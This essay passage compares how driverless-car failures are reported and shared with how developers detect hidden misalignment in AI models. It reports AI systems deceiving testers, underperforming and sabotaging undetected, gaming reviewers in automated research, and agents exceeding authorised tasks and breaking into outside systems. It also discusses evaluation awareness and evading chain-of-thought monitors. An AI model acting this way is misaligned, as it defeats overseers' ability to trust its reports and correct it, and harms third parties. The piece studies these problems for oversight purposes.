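Brooks (2026), a consumer advocate who testified on the draft in January, objected that regulators would not see disengagements and other incidents that could warn them before a crash. *Truckers’ right to repair, AVs on lawmakers’ radar* (Land Line, 2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin made a similar complaint and that a House subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February. The vote was 12 to 11, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Fox News). Tesla and Honda supported the bill. Mullin's own proposal (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Autonomous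 Vehicle Safety Data Act*) would add reports on unplanned stoppages and their effects on emergency services and public transport. Those reports would have covered the San Francisco power cut.

The SELF DRIVE Act has made slow progress. By May, the Energy and Commerce Committee had passed part of its transport legislation without major provisions on automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would write the order's incident reporting into law for driverless lorries.

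In June, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make them more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But in July it announced a $5 million, three-year consortium with an arm of SAE International to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The consortium could become a place to share data on failures, but its stated purpose is to write standards.

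### Duties in Europe and at the United Nations

European rules focus more on cars after they go on sale. Under a 2022 EU regulation, makers of fully automated vehicles must notify authorities without delay of crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag. They must report within a month any other safety problems that need a remedy, and report every year on the vehicles' performance.

UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety incidents, correct the gaps they find and report critical incidents to the approval authority.

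Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without deciding who was to blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027, so it has no results yet.

Under all three rules, companies mostly send information to an authority. A competing developer would benefit only if the authority passed the lesson on, and none of the rules gives that developer the recording.

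### Why engineers say their companies don't share

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations that work on automated driving. Half came from the traditional car industry and half from specialised developers. Their jobs included research, computer vision and managing the staff who label data. The interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes each and took place in 2023, the year of the Cruise crash.

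The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One described test cars from many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and collecting the same data over and over. Yet none reported using outside data on crashes or near misses to design their own systems. They used public datasets for things like training staff and comparing algorithms.

Researchers had often blamed privacy and the size of the data for companies not sharing it. The interviewees thought companies could overcome both problems, since most already blur faces and can reduce the amount of data they transfer. Some saw privacy as an excuse. The interviewees worried most about what the data would reveal about the company that collected it.

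One interviewee's team had noticed that a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up lying on the ground after a bad collision, so they used a person on the ground as a sign of a serious event. A competitor that received the resulting clips would learn that trick without having to discover it. The recordings could also expose unreleased sensors, the design of the networks or the situations where the cars still fail, and they might show who was at fault, including customers who were looking at their phones.

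Finding and labelling these events is also expensive. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data, all in the United States. "The data is the new gold," one interviewee said. Another said that everybody seemed to think their own company had a unique advantage.

The study is good evidence of how engineers think, but Sandhaus and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, which may have favoured people who were more open than others at their companies. One person also can't represent a whole company. None of the twelve participants worked in a legal role, so they may have underestimated the privacy and liability problems that a company's lawyers would raise.

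Sandhaus and colleagues propose separating safety lessons from design secrets. For instance, companies could contribute dangerous scenes to a shared simulator without revealing how their own software handles them. Universities could act as go-betweens if they insisted on publishing usable data, and governments could help pay for preparing it. One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which a shared model trains on each company's data in turn without the data leaving that company. That would be difficult if the companies' cameras and lidar differed, because the shared model needs inputs that every company can supply.

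### What a rival's failure is worth

Under the long-tail model, in which a fleet still has about 10/*n* failures per million miles after *n* million miles, the leading company has little reason to share its data. Suppose a newcomer has driven 2 million miles and the leader 270 million, roughly the positions of Tesla's taxis and Waymo. If they pool every failure and every fix, the newcomer's rate falls from 5 per million miles to about 0.037, while the leader's falls by less than 1 per cent.

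Five fleets of equal size would all have a reason to pool their data. If each had driven 50 million miles, pooling would cut each fleet's rate from 0.2 to 0.04.

These gains assume that every lesson applies to every car. If half of the newcomer's failures are specific to its own software, it will still have about 2.5 failures per million miles after pooling, and outside data can't reduce that rate. The value of sharing therefore depends mainly on how many failures the fleets have in common.

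### Sharing schemes that already work

Aviation has the best-known model for sharing data on failures. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before publishing the reports. The FAA normally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports. Airlines used to study flight recorders only after crashes, but they now also analyse data from routine flights.

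Airlines often fly the same models of aircraft, so a fault one airline finds usually matters to others, but driverless-car developers each write their own software and may not share the same faults. In aviation, the person who made the mistake also reports it, and immunity gives that person a reason to be honest. A driverless car has no pilot to protect, so the equivalent would be protection for the company, which would be harder to justify to someone the car had injured.

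The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) brings together NHTSA and a group of carmakers. The carmakers send lists of which cars have which safety features to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which matches them with police crash records. Carmakers see the combined results but not each other's data. PARTS found that automatic emergency braking prevented about 46 per cent of the crashes in which 2015–2017 models would have hit the vehicle in front, and 52 per cent for 2021–2023 models. PARTS shows that competitors will share data through a neutral body, but it measures how well a common feature works and doesn't explain individual failures.

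Anyone who accepts the licence can use an open driving dataset. Waymo's licence forbids commercial use, so a rival can study its clips of rare events but not build a product on them. Sandhaus and colleagues note that most open datasets contain everyday driving. CODA is one of the exceptions and collects unusual road scenes. In tests on such scenes, object detectors' average recall fell to 12.8 per cent, meaning they missed most of the objects.

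Waymo also lets anyone download a list of its crashes with NHTSA's report numbers, so outsiders can check its claims against the federal records. No other US operator offers anything as good. The list contains no recordings that another developer could train on.

### Which failures could transfer

When a self-driving system fails, other developers can often use the road scene in which it failed, even if the software cause is irrelevant to their own systems.

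| Failure | Could others use the cause or the fix? | Could others use the scene as a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's car dragging a pedestrian | Partly: other cars may also move after a crash | Yes |
| Waymo's cars leaving while a school bus still had its lights on | No, since an update to Waymo's prediction software caused it | Yes |
| A remote assistant giving a wrong answer about a school bus | Yes, in staff training and in how far cars trust the answer | Yes |
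| A car braking for a stop sign on a billboard | Partly, if the other car relies on similar cameras | Yes |
| Pony.ai's car shutting down over a rounding difference | Only as a general warning | No, because the scene was ordinary |
| Hundreds of cars stopping in a power cut | Partly, in staffing and in how cars ask for help | Yes, if the test simulates a whole fleet |
| An error in one company's map | No | Rarely |

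Lessons from failures to follow rules or respond to people directing traffic probably transfer best between developers, because every developer's cars meet the same police officers and school buses. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to driverless-car developers about cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and cones. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA described "a clear pattern". A letter like this is a simple form of sharing. Every developer can use it to decide which scenes to test, but it lacks the measurements an engineer would need to rebuild one.

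Raw recordings transfer less well between companies because their cars carry different sensors. A roof camera can see a child whom a parked car hides from a camera behind the windscreen, and a system without lidar can't use lidar data directly. Even so, training on Waymo's rare scenes improved an NVIDIA model in some kinds of scene.

A description of the scene avoids much of the sensor problem because each developer could rebuild the scene with its own simulated sensors. The description could give the layout of the road, the position and speed of everyone on it, and what the car did wrong. It would also protect privacy better than video, although an exact time and place could still identify someone. It would leave out details such as glare or an odd reflection, so it would help least with failures of perception.

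### The case against compulsory sharing

The interviewees reasonably fear that sharing data would help competitors. If Waymo had to hand over every difficult scene it found, it would have less reason to pay people to find them. But a robotaxi company has to find dangerous failures anyway to keep its permits and avoid injuring people. Regulators could also require companies to share only the scenes behind serious incidents, and publish them after the company has had time to install a fix.

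More seriously, companies can report only what they notice. If they must disclose every near miss their software flags, they have a reason to build software that flags fewer. The federal order already has a mild version of this problem, because its reporting deadline depends on when a company learns of an incident. Any wider reporting duty would need to specify how companies search their logs, just as California's rule defines hard braking by speed and deceleration.

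Liability could also discourage companies from receiving reports. A developer that received a rival's report and later had the same kind of crash might have to explain in court why it had not acted. That risk could make companies take the reports seriously, but it could also keep them out of a voluntary scheme.

For serious failures, the benefits of sharing scene descriptions seem to outweigh these drawbacks. The companies already have the recordings, and a description reveals much less about their software than the data the interviewees wanted to protect. A voluntary scheme probably wouldn't attract the company with the most to contribute, because it would learn the least from the others, so regulators would have to make sharing a condition of a permit or pay companies to share.

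## Visible driving failures and hidden misalignment in AI models

A company can fix or share a failure only if someone notices it. Driving failures are usually visible, such as a car passing a stopped school bus. Developers of AI models, the large neural networks behind chatbots and software agents, also improve their products by finding failures and retraining. Many alignment researchers worry that a model could pursue aims its developers did not intend but behave well whenever it detects that they are watching, so the developers may never see the failure.

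### Who draws the comparison

The fullest comparison with driving is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe self-driving development as a feedback loop in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and, in turn, better software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. Self-driving took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could scale up each round.

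Narayanan and Kapoor also think the market rewarded caution, since Waymo leads while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed. Three companies are a small sample, and safety was probably not the only reason General Motors abandoned Cruise's robotaxis.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument about misaligned AI on the same gradual process. It gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. The paper calls deception by AI models "a mere engineering problem" that developers can deal with during development and after release. It doesn't claim that the driving record proves this.

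AI companies make a more general case for iteration. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that progress usually requires constantly checking ideas against "ground truth", which in AI safety means experiments on real models. There are too many possible systems and failures to work through by thought alone. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it has a commercial interest in the view that safety research needs powerful models.

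OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* likewise treats safety as a science in which developers learn from "iterative deployment", the release of successively more capable systems. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers able to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

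Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to that statement because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is about the burden of proof. Learning from releases doesn't settle how safe a system must be before release. Driverless cars had to meet some standard first, though Waymo mostly judged for itself whether they had.

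Others use the comparison with driving as a warning. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an automation expert who had worked at the federal highway safety agency linked automotive AI to at least 25 US deaths since 2016. She wrote that neither her plea to the Senate nor a fatal Autopilot crash that year had moved the government to act. Visible failures, even fatal ones, therefore do not always lead to a fix.

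### What the argument needs

The argument from driving to AI models depends on four premises: failures are visible, people survive each one, developers can test a fix, and future failures resemble past ones. The table applies these premises to cars, to AI models that fail visibly, and to a model that hides its aims.

| Premise | Self-driving cars | AI models that fail openly | A model that behaves well only when it detects a test |
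|---|---|---|---|
| Failures show themselves | Often, because a car that passes a school bus breaks a known rule and may be on video | Often, through users' complaints or records of what an agent did | No, because in tests it looks the same as a well-behaved model |
| People survive each failure | The public as a whole does, though a crash can kill | So far | Unknown, since this depends on what the model controls when it stops behaving well |
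| Developers can test a fix | Yes, by rebuilding the scene, though simulations leave things out | Mostly, with tests they kept out of training | Not by behaviour alone, because the model may pass by detecting the test |
| The next failures resemble the last | Mostly, because roads and traffic law change slowly | Less reliably, because each model can do new kinds of task | Perhaps not, if the harmful behaviour waits until it can succeed |

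The first row depends on both a rule and a record of what happened. The law specifies when a car must stop for a school bus, and Austin's buses carried cameras, so the school district could show that Waymo's cars were still passing them. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction between transport and social media. After a crash, people can usually trace the harm to the product, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. A chatbot that subtly flatters millions of people would be closer to social media, even if it had no hidden aims.

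A car's size and speed limit how many people one mistake can hurt. Shared software weakens that limit, as when hundreds of Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut. An AI model can also run in many copies, and its actions on a computer network have no comparable physical limit.

In the long-tail model, new faults in each release keep the failure rate above a floor, which rises as developers become less likely to notice and fix each fault. If the chance of noticing and fixing a fault fell from one in two to one in 20, the floor would be ten times as high. An AI model that hid its failures from developers would lower this chance and so raise the floor.

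### Training that hides problems

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that repeated fixing can make the remaining failures harder to see. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. They fix some faults, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers keep running into problems.

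Wentworth sees the same effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If the raters consistently overlook some type of mistake, training favours answers that contain it over answers with mistakes they catch. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it damages the developers' ability to see what is wrong.

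The mechanism is plausible, and driving has mild versions of it. Waymo trains its driving software partly on the judgements of its Critic, so the software could learn to drive in ways that the Critic wrongly approves. But Wentworth, who accepts that RLHF fixes some problems, argues his case without measuring how often it hides problems compared with how often it removes them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such training has effectively reduced harmful and biased outputs, which is compatible with Wentworth's worry about the problems that remain.

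His essay also covers failures that nobody thinks to look for. He imagines asking an AI model for a cheap fusion generator to run in a garage. The generator works as promised and the plans spread, but nobody asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Tesla couldn't write a trigger for tunnels until someone there realised that tunnels were hard, but cars kept driving through them and producing evidence of the problem. The generator would produce no such evidence until someone built the bomb.

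Delay can also hide failures. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people took decades to become clear, so a laboratory test would have missed it. Self-driving developers learn within seconds whether another car cut in as predicted, while developers of a model that gives medical or political advice might wait years to learn whether the advice was good, if they ever do.

Developers could ask a trusted AI what to look for, but they would first need to know which AI to trust. In Wentworth's example, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, even if the two debate in front of him.

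Wentworth adds, quoting an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Someone can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him work out whether he should vote for her. People largely agree on what a car should do, and the points they disagree on, such as how gently to brake, matter less for safety, but deciding what a general AI model should do is part of the problem.

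He concludes that researchers should focus on worlds where iteration fails, since humanity probably survives in the others. That division is too sharp, because iteration can work well for one failure and badly for another in the same model, and researchers can sometimes turn a problem that gives little feedback into one they can test.

### Failures that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has long argued that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a misaligned system could do irreversible harm. If an AI gains enough control of the world to stop people from correcting it, nobody can use the failure to retrain it. Waymo has never faced this problem, because its staff can suspend the service after any crash.

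Earlier attempts are still useful under this argument, because engineers can learn a great deal from systems too weak to do lasting harm. The dispute is about how much of that learning carries over to systems that could. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every plan develops its solution, whether from theory or experiment, in a world where the critical feedback is missing. It recommends making each step much smaller and finding ways to iterate on the full problem.

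When self-driving developers first removed the safety driver, they had years of evidence from cars with someone at the wheel. A network that makes its decisions from the cameras, lidar and map should drive the same way when that seat is empty, so the evidence carried over fairly well, except for what happens after the point where a driver would have stepped in. A misaligned model might behave differently because its developers have given it more power or less supervision, in which case good behaviour under supervision would be weak evidence of how it would behave after the change.

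Companies that favour iteration accept part of this. Anthropic writes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that some problems might appear only once a system can understand its own situation and deceive people. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, which responds to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a model that mostly accepts correction and carefully iterate towards one that fully does. It leaves this question open, and calls trying to build a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail.

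### Three replies

The most common reply to concerns about hidden misalignment is that weaker models will show warning signs. If models begin to deceive people before they are good at it, developers will catch clumsy attempts and have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor note that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour and that better AI improves detection as well as deception. But a developer that only trains the model against the attempts it catches may be left with those it can't recognise. These warnings are most useful if the developer looks for the cause of the deception and keeps some of its detection methods out of training.

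Researchers can also deliberately build misaligned models for testing. They might train a model to write secure code except when the request mentions a certain customer, then ask another team to find the fault without telling them what it is. This tests the team's detection methods, much as running a car's old software in a rebuilt scene tests the simulation.

The result matters because a clean audit is weak evidence if the audit usually misses such faults. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden aim. If their audit finds 90 per cent of planted faults and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If it finds only 30 per cent, the chance is still about 7 per cent. Both figures assume that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but faults acquired over long training may be harder to find.

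The remaining reply is interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to examine a system's internals among the defenders' advantages. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal activity, good behaviour during a test would no longer hide them. Driving engineers can do a limited version of this when their software produces an explicit list of objects, but a language model has no equally clear internal list of aims. Anthropic named interpretability among its most promising directions in 2023, but it does not yet provide a way to approve a model for release.

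### Tests a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises its input as a test and not a real task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. Researchers usually measure this from what a model writes in its reasoning, so they may miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it.

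A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If it does behave differently, the effect on the results depends on how many tests it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks it takes to be real and never in a task it recognises as a test. In 10,000 test tasks, developers would see about 100 failures if the model recognised none of the tests, about 79 if it recognised 20.6 per cent, and about one if it recognised 99 per cent. Seventy-nine failures are still plenty to study, so the 2025 figure of 20.6 per cent would distort an average result only slightly. But the increase in recognition is worrying, and tests of deception may be easier to recognise than ordinary tasks.

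Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before it answers or acts. This text can show what the model planned even when the final answer looks fine. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes documentation for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra that reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform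 in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

These tests show what Astra can do when instructed to hide, so they are not evidence that it hides on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

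The drop in flags is hard to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor. If the monitors had caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40 per cent of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. OpenAI's overview gives no detection rate for either model in that simulation. Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

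### Ten failures that researchers could measure

Iteration on AI models seems to work well when developers can measure the failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten failures, including flattery, deception, made-up claims and obeying harmful requests that use a trick to get past the model's refusals. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

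For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, it has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark. The evaluator also checked for regressions by rejecting methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

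For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all multi-turn conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A driving developer that trained only on Andy Weedman's billboard would face the same problem.

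Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also proposed methods and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best methods did better on the seven failures the researchers covered. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck.

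Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. The team excluded these runs, but the figure includes only the cheating they detected. The reviewer that approved the agents' code ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may have missed the same problems.

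The study is good evidence for iterating on visible failures but much weaker evidence about hidden ones, because all ten failures it covered already had public benchmarks. "Deception" here meant that a model under pressure stated something it had the information to know was false, which a test can check. Most of the experiments used models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, which are probably too weak to hide anything deliberately, though the team also ran the method on models of 32 and 72 billion weights. In an early test on a version of Claude Opus 4.8, about 2,400 training examples brought the model close to the released version's scores on the same ten failures.

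*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong with harder problems. Much alignment research requires judgement that people can't easily check, so automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then fail to align the next model while believing they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues largely agree, since they chose their ten failures partly because fixed benchmarks, rather than human judgement, determine whether a method works.

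### Failures that OpenAI caught before release

OpenAI went through something close to the driving loop in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model, added monitoring and restored limited access.

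One ordinary cause was that the models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training on this skill kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI reports that improving the models' performance on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, but it directly supports the idea that fixes for observed failures can carry over.

The same incidents show how a failure can get past a check even when the model has no hidden plan. Each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI writes that a model working over a long period can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them, so the company's new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

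In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deception than in its predecessor. The model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. Self-driving developers face a similar trade-off when a car that avoids more collisions also gets stuck more often.

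The decision shows that pre-release tests can catch misaligned behaviour in a very capable model, and that a company will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. The testers could catch the model's false reports by comparing them with a record of its actions. If a model behaved well throughout the tests, they couldn't show how it would behave outside them.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the root cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The search for a cause is the more reassuring part. If OpenAI only rewarded honest-looking reports, it would risk the problem Wentworth describes, because a later model might learn which false reports testers can't check.

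OpenAI has also missed failures until they reached other people's systems. In July, its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Engadget lists other targets, including Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. In a report on misalignment, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

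### Hidden failures on the road

Driving has hidden failures too. When a car avoids a crash by luck or misperceives something without consequence, nobody complains and the log looks like ordinary driving. Developers and outsiders have found ways to detect such cases, and some of these methods have rough equivalents for AI models.

| Hidden driving failure | What can reveal it | Closest equivalent for an AI model | Main weakness of the equivalent |
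|---|---|---|---|
| The software overlooks or misplaces an object, but nothing happens | A second sensor, a larger network or later frames of the recording | Another model that reviews the transcript and the actions | The two models may miss the same things |
| A car has a lucky escape | Simulation in which the other person moves differently | Running the task again with changed details | The model may recognise the new version as a test |
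| A supposedly repaired car still breaks a rule | Cameras on school buses and in bystanders' hands | Logs kept by the websites and companies an agent uses | Each outsider sees only a fragment |
| A whole fleet fails at once | Riders, residents and the press | Users who compare notes, or a victim who investigates | The harm may already have happened |

Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes social media videos of Waymo's cars stuck during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo would have known about the stoppages without the videos, but the public might not have. Outsiders have mattered most when a company's own account was incomplete or too favourable, as with Waymo's account of its school-bus repair and Cruise's first reports on the pedestrian its car had dragged.

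Developers can also search for failures before they occur. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer*, the researcher Corso explains that finding any failure is too easy a goal for a car in a city, because some strange situation will always cause a crash. A more useful search looks for the most likely failures and then estimates their probability. OpenAI does the easier part, finding failures, for Astra by running automated attempts to break its safeguards and retesting attacks that worked on earlier models. Estimating probabilities is harder, partly because the model may behave differently in real use than in the search.

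Most methods of detecting driving failures work because the car doesn't change its behaviour in response to them. Waymo's software doesn't stop more carefully for school buses that have cameras, so the violations those cameras record are a fair sample of what the cars do elsewhere. If it did, Austin's videos would make a repair look successful while children on other routes remained at risk. Volkswagen deliberately did something similar with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road.

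The equivalent for AI models is to measure their behaviour when they have no sign of being tested, for example by auditing a random sample of real tasks. OpenAI partly does this by monitoring every tool-using task in Astra's public release, although it runs the monitor itself and Astra can sometimes evade similar monitors. A model that recognised the monitoring would also have a reason to behave well in all its tasks, which would at least prevent harm while the monitoring worked.

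Outside records are also limited because some failures would have no outside witness. Hugging Face could notice a break-in to its systems. But if an AI agent doing safety research quietly skewed an experiment so that the next model looked safer than it was, no website would log the damage and no customer would complain. Only someone who repeated the experiment independently, or could read the agent's aims from its internal activity, would be likely to find out.
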